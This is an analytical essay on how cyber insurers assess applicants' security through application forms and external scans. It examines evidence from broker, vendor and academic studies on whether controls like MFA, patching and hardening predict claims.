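Interviews give a somewhat more favorable picture of how insurers use security information. Underwriters told Woods that many technical controls would not necessarily change the price but could affect whether they offered cover. Insurers may therefore refuse an applicant who lacks an important safeguard, where the models predict a surcharge. Rate schedules don't record refusals, so they probably understate how much security matters to insurers.

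Woods also asked the underwriters to rate the importance of each part of ISO/IEC 27002, and compared the ratings with the 1,043 questions on the eleven application forms. The two did not match well. Underwriters rated access control, encryption and keeping track of equipment highly, but their forms had relatively few questions on these topics. The forms had more questions about written policies and who was responsible for what, which the underwriters rated lower. Underwriters may cover the missing topics by phone, or one or two good questions about encryption may be enough. The ratings may also be too generous, since no underwriter called any part of the standard unimportant.

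On the calls, underwriters try to judge an applicant's "security culture". One asked for the chief information security officer's CV, because anyone insuring a single plane would want to see the pilot's. Another checked whether the officer spoke at industry events. A third admitted that none of this showed whether the rest of the team was any good.

Companies that need a lot of cover usually buy it from several insurers at once. They give all the underwriters a single presentation and answer their questions together, instead of filling in a form for each one. Most underwriters therefore see only the lead insurer's form, or none. A frontier lab would probably buy insurance this way. The underwriters can learn from each other's questions, but several insurers signing the same policy doesn't mean that each assessed the company separately.

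How closely insurers examine applicants also depends on how much they want customers. One underwriter said that when too many insurers were competing, people avoided difficult questions because they were "desperate to get the revenue in". Another complained that brokers would take "the path of least resistance". These comments are some evidence for the effect of competition that the previous section described in theory, but they come from a handful of people talking about their rivals.

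Small companies are the most likely to give up on buying a policy. Participants in a focus group run by Nurse and colleagues said that these companies see close scrutiny as an obstacle to buying, and that there are too many of them for insurers to examine each one in detail. Nobody in the group estimated the lost sales, but Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues cite a 2015 industry survey in which the application process was the second-largest obstacle to selling cyber insurance.

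This is unfortunate, because small companies may have the most to gain from being asked about their security. The Geneva Association, an insurer-funded think tank, argued in 2026 that underwriting can make customers materially safer, especially small and medium-sized ones, whose main risks are negligence and oversights. A question about backups might prompt a small-business owner to make some, but it would do much less for a company that already employs a security team.

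### What has changed by 2025 and 2026

Insurers have revised their questions since these studies. In the filings from 2007 to 2017, two-factor authentication came up less often than measures such as firewalls and encryption. Nurse and colleagues' focus group wanted to know more about whether clients tested their backups. The Association of British Insurers now includes both subjects in its list of typical questions. False answers about multi-factor authentication have led to at least one lawsuit.

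*Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025), from the American cyber insurer At-Bay, is eleven pages long and has a section on security controls. It therefore requires more from a returning customer than the brief "no changes" renewals that an underwriter described to Nurse and colleagues. But it opens with the applicant's industry, revenue and number of employees, much as the older forms did, and the first question under security controls is about what the applicant stores. At-Bay also wants a list of the applicant's websites and email domains, which an insurer needs to run an external scan. Other insurers may ask for more or less.

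US regulators now have better statistics on which cyber policies insurers sell and for how much. The NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that insurers now have to separate policies that cover only cyber risks from cyber cover added to another policy. Regulators also get figures for each state for the first time. The statistics don't cover what insurers ask about security, which still has to be found in the application forms.

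### Connecting answers to claims

Application forms and rate schedules show what insurers ask and which answers they reward, but not whether an answer is true or makes a breach less likely. An insurer has to compare many companies' answers with their later claims to find out whether companies that give good answers have fewer breaches.

Insurers have some of the necessary records. Seven of the nine insurers in Woods's survey used their own claims history to improve their assessments. One underwriter at first thought cyber risk was all about IT, but claims later suggested that 30 to 40 per cent of the problems came from human error.

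But the records are often poor. Claims staff told Nurse and colleagues that the market's standard platform made it hard to record the type of attack or the malware involved. They shared these details by other means, such as email, which made past incidents hard to search and analyse. Nobody in the focus group thought a shared industry database would work, because insurers that had spent years building up their data did not want rivals to benefit from it.

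Romanosky proposed in 2022 that insurers merge their application data with their claims data and measure which controls are associated with fewer breaches. An insurer that did this could replace a guess like 0.80 with a number tested against its claims data.

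## Whether questionnaire answers predict claims

In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published a study similar to the one Romanosky had proposed. A broker sees what its customers report about their security and the insurance claims they later file. Marsh McLennan also advises companies on security, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that its questionnaire is useful.

### Matching answers to claims

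Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* draws on a self-assessment with hundreds of questions. US and Canadian customers had filled it in, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*. The analysts compared the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, counting both paid claims and incidents that customers reported to their insurers but that led to no insured loss. They found that 9.6 per cent of organisations had a claim or incident. This is far above the 0.3 per cent a year that Woods cited for most industries, probably because ransomware was surging and the count included unpaid incidents.

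The analysts turned every answer into a yes or a no. On one question about devices, for example, only companies that reported coverage of at least 75 per cent counted as a yes. They then gave each question a score:

signal strength = share of "no" companies with an event ÷ share of "yes" companies with an event

If 12 per cent of companies without a control had an event, and 6 per cent of companies with it, the signal strength is 2. These are some of the highest scores:

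| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| A tool that manages administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, which protects laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| A security operations centre, which monitors alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
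| Fake phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Hardening came first by a wide margin, which surprised Marsh McLennan because insurers had mostly been asking about other controls. But almost every company had it, so the score depends on the few that did not. The published figures imply that about 8 per cent of companies with hardening had an event, and about 45 per cent of those without. The report doesn't give the number of companies. If there were 500, only 20 would have lacked hardening, and about nine of those would have had an event. If four of those nine had avoided one, the score would have been about 3.

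Marsh McLennan also published no margins of error and no count of the events behind each score. It said in its press release that it had analysed hundreds of capabilities, tools and techniques, but it ranked only the ten strongest results in the report. The highest of many noisy scores are usually high partly by chance.

The target for patching critical flaws has a lower score than the one for high-severity flaws, which is odd because critical flaws are more dangerous and fixing them quickly should help more. Computer Weekly suggests that attackers exploit critical flaws too fast for a seven-day target to help much. A company that patches even less urgent flaws within a week may also be well run in general. If so, an insurer could use the answer as a sign of diligence, even if the patching itself prevented few claims.

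### The puzzle of partial multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) scored poorly, with a signal strength of 1.25 when required for all remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Taken literally, a score of 0.85 means that companies with the control had about 18 per cent more events than companies without it. Answering yes to all three questions had a higher combined score of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps only when a company uses it broadly.

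This is plausible, since an attacker who encounters MFA at one entrance can look for another without it, but the numbers don't quite fit. If the 1.44 compares companies that had all three protections with everyone else, then companies that protected their administrator accounts but left a gap elsewhere must have had more events than companies that didn't protect those accounts at all. A gap can explain why partial MFA doesn't help, but not why it would make events more likely.

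Large companies, which attract more attackers, may have been more likely to introduce MFA in stages. Some companies may have adopted it because of an attack, which can't be ruled out because the report gives dates for the claims but not for the answers. The result could also be due to chance. If the study covered 500 companies and 80 per cent had MFA on administrator accounts, a score of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 1.7.

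### How a comparison can mislead

Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, so its result for a control also reflects anything else that the control's users have in common, such as their industry. In the study, 18.8 per cent of educational institutions had an event, against 7.0 per cent of manufacturers, and 63 per cent of educational institutions had advanced endpoint security, against 83 per cent of manufacturers. If endpoint security did nothing and the sample were half manufacturers and half educational institutions, the control would still have a signal strength of 1.25, the same as MFA for remote logins, only because organisations without it were more likely to be in education.

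An insurer that only wants to predict claims may not need to know why a questionnaire answer predicts them until it offers a discount for that answer. A badly run company can then buy the software the questionnaire asks about without adopting the habits of the companies that already had it, and the answer becomes a worse predictor.

Comparing policyholders can also make a good control look useless, because insurers refuse some applicants and never see their later losses. Suppose that a company with neither MFA nor a strong security team has a 16 per cent chance of an event each year. MFA halves that chance and a strong team cuts it by three-quarters, so a company with both has a 2 per cent chance. With equal numbers of all four kinds of company, those without MFA have twice as many events as those with it. If insurers then refuse companies that have neither, the only policyholders without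 MFA are those with strong teams. Each year 4 per cent of them have an event, compared with an average of 5 per cent of policyholders with MFA. The signal strength falls from 2 to 0.8, although MFA works as well as before. Marsh McLennan reports that companies lacking any of twelve key controls were at greater risk of refusal, so this kind of selection may have lowered its scores for MFA.

Claims records have problems too. Claims staff complained to Nurse and colleagues that claims were poorly classified. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied claims from 2020 to 2024 to find attacks and failures that had hit several policyholders at once. They had to use a language model to read the free-text descriptions and label each claim. They checked 300 of the claims it had linked to shared events and found four mistakes. Better software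 may therefore fix much of the poor classification.

Henderson and colleagues point out that claims records show only what a policy insures, so they obscure losses below the deductible or above the limit, and that open claims may contain placeholder values. Of two companies that each suffer five incidents costing $40,000, one with a $25,000 deductible would make five claims, while one with a $100,000 deductible would make none. If an insurer gives its worst applicants the highest deductibles, its records will make them look safer than they are. Marsh McLennan's decision to count unpaid incidents helps, but only where customers reported them.

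### Agreement across studies

One study with these weaknesses would be weak evidence on its own. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour looked for findings that recurred across eighteen studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. (Woods also wrote the Oxford thesis that earlier sections drew on.) The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour compared how controls ranked within each study and paid less attention to effect sizes.

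The size of a company's "attack surface", the points where an outsider might get in, was the best predictor of trouble, followed by how quickly the company patched its software. Marsh McLennan's result for hardening is part of the evidence for the attack surface finding. Marsh was also involved in two of the studies behind the patching result, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Much of the other evidence comes from external scans rather than questionnaires.

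Some of a company's attack surface comes from its size. Woods and Seymour cite a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims. It may therefore be sensible for size and sector to determine most of the price, as the underwriter guessed they do.

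The review also makes the MFA result more surprising. A Microsoft study found that MFA reduced an individual account's risk of takeover by 99 per cent. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations lose some of the benefit when they adopt MFA unevenly, or that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. A study of Google accounts gives some support to the second explanation. It found that MFA tied to a device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing, but only 76 per cent of targeted ones. A frontier lab would have to worry about attackers more persistent than most of those in either study.

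Another of their examples shows how an answer about one security control can indicate how good an organisation's security is overall. Among ransomware victims, 69 per cent of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. MFA does nothing to restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour think that organisations with MFA probably had more mature security in general, and so were better able to recover.

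Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. If so, a yes-or-no questionnaire leaves out most of what an insurer needs to know. They disclose that they are both affiliated with the cyber insurer Coalition, and their sources include Coalition's own claims report. In that report, policyholders running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. An insurer can often detect such software from outside, without asking the customer.

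### Questions that wear out

Marsh McLennan repeated its analysis in 2025. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the new study covered thousands of organisations. These are again the broker's own figures, and the effects it publicised are smaller than those of 2023. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives three:

| Difference between companies | Difference in the chance of an event |
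|---|---|
| Regular drills for responding to a breach | 13% lower |
| Endpoint detection on another quarter of workstations and laptops | 10% lower |
| MFA that resists phishing, compared with MFA that does not | 9% lower |

If covering each additional quarter of a company's machines cuts the chance by another 10 per cent, full coverage cuts it by about 34 per cent compared with none. That equals a signal strength of about 1.5, whereas endpoint security scored 2.23 in 2023. Part of the drop may come from the wording, because the two studies asked different questions, and part may come from the larger sample, which usually produces less extreme results.

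Companies are also harder to tell apart when most of them give the same answer. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that, between the two studies, adoption of endpoint detection rose from 82 to 91 per cent and isolated testing of email attachments from 75 to 83 per cent. The share of companies with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 per cent, and MFA was close to universal.

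Some of this must be real improvement, and insurers may deserve part of the credit because they had made such controls a condition of cover. But that condition also gave companies a reason to answer yes even when it wasn't true. The patching question is especially easy to satisfy because it is about a target, and a company can quickly adopt a seven-day target and then regularly miss it.

The 2025 study therefore puts more weight on how thoroughly companies use their controls. Answers about this could be easier to check. An insurer that asks what share of laptops run endpoint detection can also ask for a report from the software, which would be better evidence than a ticked box.

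The result for drills is the hardest to interpret, because a drill prepares a company for what happens after a break-in. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning leads to better habits and stronger controls elsewhere. Companies that hold drills may also have been more careful to begin with. The insurer can use the answer either way, but only the first explanation implies that holding drills would make a careless company safer.

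### Cyber Essentials

The most striking claims figures come from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government. It has five basic requirements: firewalls, secure settings, control over who has access, protection against malware, and prompt updates. For the ordinary certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the company's systems.

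The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites 2022 data showing that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80 per cent fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later put the difference at 92 per cent, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. In a UK government speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the speaker cited the 92 per cent figure and said that "we can now prove" the scheme works.

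The comparison doesn't prove that the five basic precautions caused the 92 per cent reduction, because it has other possible explanations. A reduction that large equals a signal strength of 12.5, which is more than twice Marsh McLennan's score for hardening and ten times its score for MFA on remote logins. The precautions might achieve this for small companies that otherwise have almost no protection.

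The free insurance that comes with certification may explain part of the gap in claims between certified and uncertified organisations. Certified UK organisations get it if the certificate covers the whole organisation and their turnover is below £20 million, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW. Some may forget they have it and never claim. If the uncertified organisations in the comparison chose to buy their cover, adverse selection probably made them a riskier group. Both effects would widen the gap even if the certificate had no effect on security.

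Organisations that seek a certificate also seem to take security more seriously. In surveys for the evaluation, they rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Certified organisations thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls anyway. DSIT acknowledges that they "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure", though it also suspects some overconfidence in their answers.

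The scheme could support a better test. About 35 per cent of certified organisations said their main reason for first getting the certificate was that government contracts required it. These organisations had less choice, so their claims would be better evidence of the certificate's effect, because they would depend less on the kind of company that volunteers for one. Comparing the ordinary certificate with Cyber Essentials Plus would also help show how much independent testing adds to a company's own answers. The 80 and 92 per cent figures do not separate organisations by their reason for certifying or by type of certificate.

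The evidence that the controls could prevent attacks is better. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 45 real breaches step by step and marks where a control would have blocked the attacker. The five controls could have stopped most attacks early. Once attackers were further inside, companies often also needed other measures, such as backups and monitoring. This is a reason to expect fewer claims from companies that apply the controls properly. But the researchers judged each case in hindsight, and a certificate based on self-assessment doesn't guarantee that a company applies the controls every day.

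### What insurers' profits show

Trout points out that cyber insurers have mostly avoided losing money, which one might not expect if they knew little about their customers. In 2017 two destructive attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world, and NotPetya alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses. The US cyber insurance market still had a loss ratio of 32.4 per cent that year, meaning claims used up less than a third of premiums. Premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout concludes that insurers price the risk fairly well overall.

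The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Trout gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual target and treats anything below 40 as a sign of overpricing, so 32.4 per cent suggests that insurers charged too much. Some NotPetya losses also fell outside cyber insurance. The drug company Merck, for instance, claimed its $1.4 billion loss under property policies.

Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which few insurers had foreseen. In a later paper, Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters might have limited the surge in ransomware if they had agreed on minimum requirements such as MFA much earlier. If they are right, many insured companies had a weakness that insurers could have asked about.

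Trout concedes that even a steady profit reveals little about individual policyholders. In the hypothetical market from the section on economic models, expected losses are $200,000 a year for a careful firm and $400,000 for a careless one. An insurer that can't tell them apart could charge every firm $600,000, while one that can might charge careful firms $400,000 and careless firms $800,000. If each insurer covers equal numbers of careful and careless firms, both expect a loss ratio of 50 per cent. Henderson and colleagues think that insurers have enough data to price everyday losses from details such as industry and company size, which requires no knowledge of security effort.

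Differences between insurers might be more revealing than the market average. Trout and colleagues divided the twenty largest US cyber insurance groups into quarters by loss ratio. The quarter with the lowest ratios averaged 29 per cent over several years and was consistently well below the market. The gap between the lowest and highest quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain these gaps, and that the best insurers must also be choosing safer customers, requiring better controls and helping customers prevent losses.

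But sorting insurers by their results creates a gap even when they are all equally good. Suppose twenty identical insurers each have an expected loss ratio of 50 per cent, and luck typically moves each one's result by 15 points in either direction. The best five would average about 32 per cent and the worst five about 68. Luck alone would produce a gap of 53 points only if the typical swing were about 22 points. A swing that large is possible for an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums, because two extra claims of $10 million would move its ratio by 20 points. It is much less likely for the largest insurers, so luck probably explains only part of the gap.

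A general rise in claims could explain the wider gap in 2020. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40 per cent while premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74.

An insurer can also get a low loss ratio by charging more. If two insurers each expect $600,000 in claims from similar customers, but one collects $1 million in premiums and the other $1.5 million, their loss ratios are 60 and 40 per cent. The second may simply be able to charge more because it has a better reputation or more loyal brokers. Narrower policies also lower the ratio, and Trout attributes some of the industry's profits to exclusions and low limits.

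An insurer can choose lower-risk customers without judging their security. One that preferred manufacturers to schools in 2021 would probably have had fewer claims even if it had ignored their answers about security. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which losses to insured businesses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent. Insurers may have helped the businesses they covered, but they had also turned away some of the riskiest applicants.

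The best evidence for Trout and colleagues' view is that some specialist insurers known for their security services, including Beazley and Corvus, report low loss ratios. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers had some of the lowest loss ratios year after year while covering customers similar to their rivals'. Luck rarely lasts that long, and with similar customers, the choice of industry couldn't explain the difference.

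Insurers could also learn from the timing of their own renewals. Suppose an insurer starts requiring MFA at each customer's next renewal. Customers who renew in the first half of the year must comply about six months before the rest, regardless of how careful they are. If their claims fall first, the requirement probably caused the drop. But a single insurer may again have too few claims to tell. With 2,000 policyholders and a claim frequency of 3 per cent a year, it would expect about 15 claims in six months from the half that had not yet complied. If MFA halved the risk, it would expect seven or eight from the other half, a difference that could easily be chance. Several insurers could get a clearer result by pooling their data. In 2021 a group of large insurers founded CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and gives them the analysis, although participants in Nurse and colleagues'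 focus group had doubted that competitors would ever share data.

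## Whether external scans predict claims

A company can't easily hide a server connected to the internet, so an external scan gives an insurer some evidence beyond the company's own word. Brokers, rating vendors and academics have compared scan results with claims and breaches to find out how well the scans predict them.

### What a scan detects

SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes three steps in building a rating. The vendor maps the internet addresses and domains a company owns or uses, observes settings and events on them, and turns the observations into scores.

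Matching a company to its devices on the internet is difficult. To scan Calder Freight, the fictional haulage company, a vendor would start from its web domain and look for its IP addresses, the numbers that identify those devices. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) explain in *Scoring the Unscorables* that no single directory records who uses which address, that companies don't have to keep their entries up to date, and that cloud providers often rotate addresses. The vendor might miss a server that Calder acquired along with another company, or attribute someone else's machine to Calder. Many small companies have no addresses of their own, which leaves little to scan.

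The vendor then checks each address it has found. These are some common measures, mostly with the definitions in Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, a study of data from the vendor Bitsight:

| Measure | What the vendor looks for |
|---|---|
| Open ports | Services that accept connections from the internet |
| Patching speed | Known flaws in the company's software, and how long they stay unfixed |
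| Certificates | Whether the company has properly set up the certificates that secure its connections |
| Email settings | Public records that help recipients spot mail forged in the company's name |
| Desktop and mobile software | Out-of-date browsers and operating systems on devices that go online |
| Infections | Company devices that send spam or belong to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers |

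Suppose Calder's IT staff turn on Remote Desktop, which lets someone operate a Windows computer from elsewhere, and leave it open to the internet. A scan would find the open port, and so would criminals, who run similar scans to choose victims.

Patching is harder to observe. A scan can read the version number that a server reports, match it to a list of known flaws, and check again later. Some software makers fix a flaw without changing the version number, which can cause false alarms. In November 2026 the vendor Black Kite flagged a critical unpatched flaw at one in three of the 18,160 AI suppliers it had scanned. Black Kite's research chief called each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole" (Hinton, 2026, *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*). Some insurers use this data to decide whether to offer cover.

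Black Kite's own example of an attack through a supplier would have been very hard to catch with external scans. In March 2026 attackers released a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, which was available for only 40 minutes. The AI data company Mercor installed it and later reported a breach.

In the last step, the vendor combines the results into a score. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors keep their formulas secret and that not every check applies to every company. If Calder doesn't use a certain kind of email protection, for example, the vendor can't check whether Calder set it up correctly. In the paper's data from one vendor, organisations with lower scores tended to have fewer applicable checks, so some of the worst scores may depend on the least evidence.

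### Gallagher Re's first test

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has access to many insurers' claims because insurers are its customers. Its report *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) covers a large sample of policies from an 18-month period, across industries, company sizes and countries, and the claims that followed. Bitsight supplied scan data for each company from the date its policy began. The timing matters because a scan made after a breach might reflect the damage or the repairs.

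The analysts tested 22 of Bitsight's risk factors alongside facts about each company, such as revenue, industry and country. They trained a gradient-boosted model on 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, with no company in both parts. This kind of model builds a long series of simple decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. One tree might split companies by revenue and then split the large ones by patching speed. The model gives weight to a scan factor only if that factor improves the predictions.

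Revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in the scan data. Most of the scan data added nothing, partly because many of the factors overlapped. A company that lets its certificates expire is probably slow to install patches too, so an insurer that knows one of these facts learns little from the other. The factors that helped included patching speed, open ports, mobile app security, and a group of three web security measures.

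Patching speed was a better predictor when the analysts used a full year of results instead of one day's. This is encouraging for measuring security effort, because a company that tidies up its systems the week before renewal can't so easily change a year's record of its habits.

The analysts then sorted policies into five equal groups by predicted risk. The worst fifth stood out, but the other four were hard to tell apart. Gallagher Re suggests that criminals who spread ransomware often search automatically for easy openings, so a company without any probably avoids most untargeted attacks. Such a company could still be an easy target for someone willing to spend months on it, which matters more for a frontier lab than for Calder.

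The pattern was different for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The worst 60 per cent of companies had a raised risk of this fraud. Many of these frauds work by deceiving staff, and a scan reveals little about how staff would react.

The test had some weaknesses. The analysts split the data at random, so the training and test companies came from the same period. The results show that the patterns held for other companies, but not that they would hold a year later. *External Scanning for Insurance* (Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter, 2022), a set of slides on the project, reports that about 5 per cent of firms had a loss in a given year, and that so few losses made it hard to build a stable model.

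Gallagher Re also compared five vendors' rankings of the same companies. The rankings were inconsistent, and the overall scores often gave weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. Hanad and colleagues cite an academic comparison by Keskin and others that also found substantial disagreement. If one vendor ranks Calder among the safest companies and another among the riskiest, an insurer that buys only one rating won't know that the vendors disagree.

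### The sevenfold gap

The follow-up, Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), covered more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries, with over 1,000 claims above a minimum size. Bitsight again supplied the scan data but had no access to the claims. The worst fifth of companies were 6.93 times as likely to make a claim as the best fifth.

Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) reported this figure as the difference between companies with weak and strong security controls. But the model behind it also used each company's revenue, industry, location and policy limit. With scan data alone, the worst fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim.

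Even the smaller ratio doesn't measure security effort alone. After revenue, the best predictor in the full model was the number of IP addresses a company had. A company with more addresses has a larger attack surface, even if it looks after each one equally well. (The number of addresses had surprisingly little to do with revenue, so it may still help an insurer find large companies with few exposed systems.)

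Some of the other predictors are odd. Bitsight maps some companies' systems by computer alone and has staff check the maps of others. Companies whose maps had been checked were more likely to make a claim, whatever their revenue. Perhaps the staff find more of a company's systems, or spend their time on companies that attract more attention. Neither explanation would mean that the company was careless. Companies that visibly used a certain email security product also had a higher predicted risk. Gallagher Re suspects that the product is visible from outside only when someone has set it up badly.

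The order of the predictors is uncertain too. Patching speed ranks first in a chart of Bitsight's risk factors, but in the lower half of a chart that also includes revenue and other facts. Gallagher Re warns that its model can split importance between overlapping factors. The top-ranked factor therefore may not be the one an insurer's customers most need to fix.

### What the gap means for a single company

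This example assumes 5,000 insured firms, sorted into fifths by predicted risk, with no firm making more than one claim a year. The sevenfold ratio between the best and worst fifths comes from the 2024 study, and the other figures are invented.

| Group of 1,000 firms | Yearly claim rate | Claims | Firms without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.7% | 7 | 993 |
| Second | 1.0% | 10 | 990 |
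| Third | 1.4% | 14 | 986 |
| Fourth | 2.0% | 20 | 980 |
| Worst fifth | 4.9% | 49 | 951 |

The worst fifth of firms make 49 of the 100 claims, so an insurer would want to know which firms they are. Yet 95 per cent of these firms have no claim that year, and about 78 per cent would have none over five years if their claim rate stayed the same. Someone who used the ranking to predict which firms would suffer a breach would be wrong about most firms in the worst group and would miss the 51 claims from the other groups.

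The overall claim rate here is 2 per cent. US regulators at the NAIC counted nearly 50,000 claims on about 4.37 million policies in 2024, or a little over one per hundred. At a lower rate, an even larger share of the worst fifth would make no claim during the year.

An insurer can profit from the ranking without being right about any particular firm. Gallagher Re estimates that removing the worst fifth of companies would have cut the loss ratio in its study by 16.35 per cent. In the illustration, if all firms paid the same premium and all claims cost the same, removing the worst fifth would eliminate 20 per cent of premiums and 49 per cent of claims, cutting the loss ratio by 36 per cent. Gallagher Re's figure may be lower because the riskiest firms tend to be large and already pay more. The study's summary also links the estimate to the ranking from scan data alone, which separates firms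 less sharply.

### Studies with the rating vendors

Marsh McLennan has also compared security ratings with its records of cyber incidents, in one study using Bitsight's data and another using SecurityScorecard's. Both vendors sell ratings to insurers, and each published the study of its own product. Gallagher Re also has a commercial interest, because it turned its model into a tool for insurers.

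For the Bitsight study, published in 2022, Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings data on 365,000 organisations with data on incidents from 2018 to 2021, which it didn't share with Bitsight. It found a statistically significant correlation with incidents for Bitsight's overall rating and 13 narrower measures, of which patching speed had the strongest. The published report ranks the measures but doesn't give the size of any correlation, and in a sample that large even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant.

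Botnet infections came sixth in that ranking but added nothing in Gallagher Re's 2023 study. Both results can be right if botnet infections are more common at companies that also patch slowly. Infections would then correlate with incidents but add little once an insurer knows the patching speed. Gallagher Re says a major weakness of earlier studies is that they tested factors one at a time.

Staff from both companies worked on the SecurityScorecard study. It matched ratings to incidents from 2019 to 2021 for about 12,000 organisations, of which 3.1 per cent had an incident. Seven factors predicted incidents. The strongest was endpoint security, which here mostly means up-to-date browsers and operating systems. The team corrected for the number of factors it had tested, which lowers the risk of reporting a chance result.

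The same study shows how much of the difference between companies an insurer could predict without any scan:

| Annual revenue | Organisations | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 8,092 | 1.6% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 3,062 | 7.0% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 559 | 9.3% |
| Over $1 billion | 955 | 9.9% |

The largest companies had an incident about six times as often as the smallest. That is nearly as big as Gallagher Re's sevenfold gap, although the groups aren't fifths and the two studies counted different events. (The rates in the table imply an overall rate closer to 3.9 per cent than 3.1, which the study doesn't explain.)

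The team also looked for factors that predicted incidents within each revenue group, which is a better test of whether ratings measure more than size. Endpoint security still predicted incidents among companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million and among those above $1 billion. The group in between had only 559 companies, and its results were statistical noise. Ratings seem to contain some information beyond size, but the sample was too small to show this for every revenue group.

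The vendors advertise larger differences. Hanad and colleagues cite Bitsight's statement that companies rated 400 or below, on a scale from 250 to 900, are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as companies rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard says that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. Both comparisons leave out companies with middling ratings, which makes a rating look more predictive than it would be for a typical applicant, who is probably neither an A nor an F.

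### Academic tests

Academics have fewer claims to study than brokers, but they usually have less commercial interest in the results. Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk* reports that researchers from Vanderbilt University and the University of Central Florida compared hospitals' Bitsight ratings with their data breaches, and linked ratings of 400 or lower to a significant risk of a breach. Burton works for Bitsight, but the study appeared in a medical informatics journal. Because the study compared only hospitals, differences between industries can't explain the result, though differences in hospital size might.

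Sarabi and colleagues tried to rate companies that have no IP addresses to scan. Their program visited each organisation's website and recorded the technologies it used, such as its publishing software and advertising tools. They trained a model to distinguish about 1,750 organisations that had suffered an incident in 2022 or 2023 from about 4,000 with no known incident. Given one organisation of each kind, the model ranked the one with the incident as riskier 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Karir, one of the three researchers, works for a firm that analyses cyber risk.

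A model given only an organisation's sector reached 91 per cent on one of the study's two sets of incidents and 81 per cent on the other, which covered ransomware. Adding the website data raised these figures to 95 and 90 per cent. The first set contained many schools and colleges, while the organisations without an incident came from a list of popular websites. Some of the model's success may therefore come from differences in the type of organisation. One of its most influential inputs was the use of Omni CMS, publishing software marketed to universities.

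The program also visited the websites after the incidents. When Sarabi and colleagues used archived copies from before the incidents, accuracy fell, especially for ransomware. They attribute the drop to gaps in the archive, and they have some evidence for this, since a model that used recent visits but only the technologies visible in the archive lost nearly as much accuracy. Still, the method has not been properly tested for whether it can forecast incidents.

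Accuracy on a balanced sample can also mislead an insurer, because real breaches are rare. At one setting, the model flagged roughly 80 per cent of the organisations with an incident and 20 per cent of those without one. Among the 5,000 firms in the illustration, it would flag 80 of the 100 that make a claim and 980 of the 4,900 that don't. Only about 7.5 per cent of the flagged firms would make a claim.

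Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) looked further beyond security in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, using 527 facts about each business, including its customer reviews, location and opening hours. They compared models given all these facts with models given little more than revenue and industry. With the extra facts, the best score on new data rose from just under 0.63 to 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for identifying the right types of incident.

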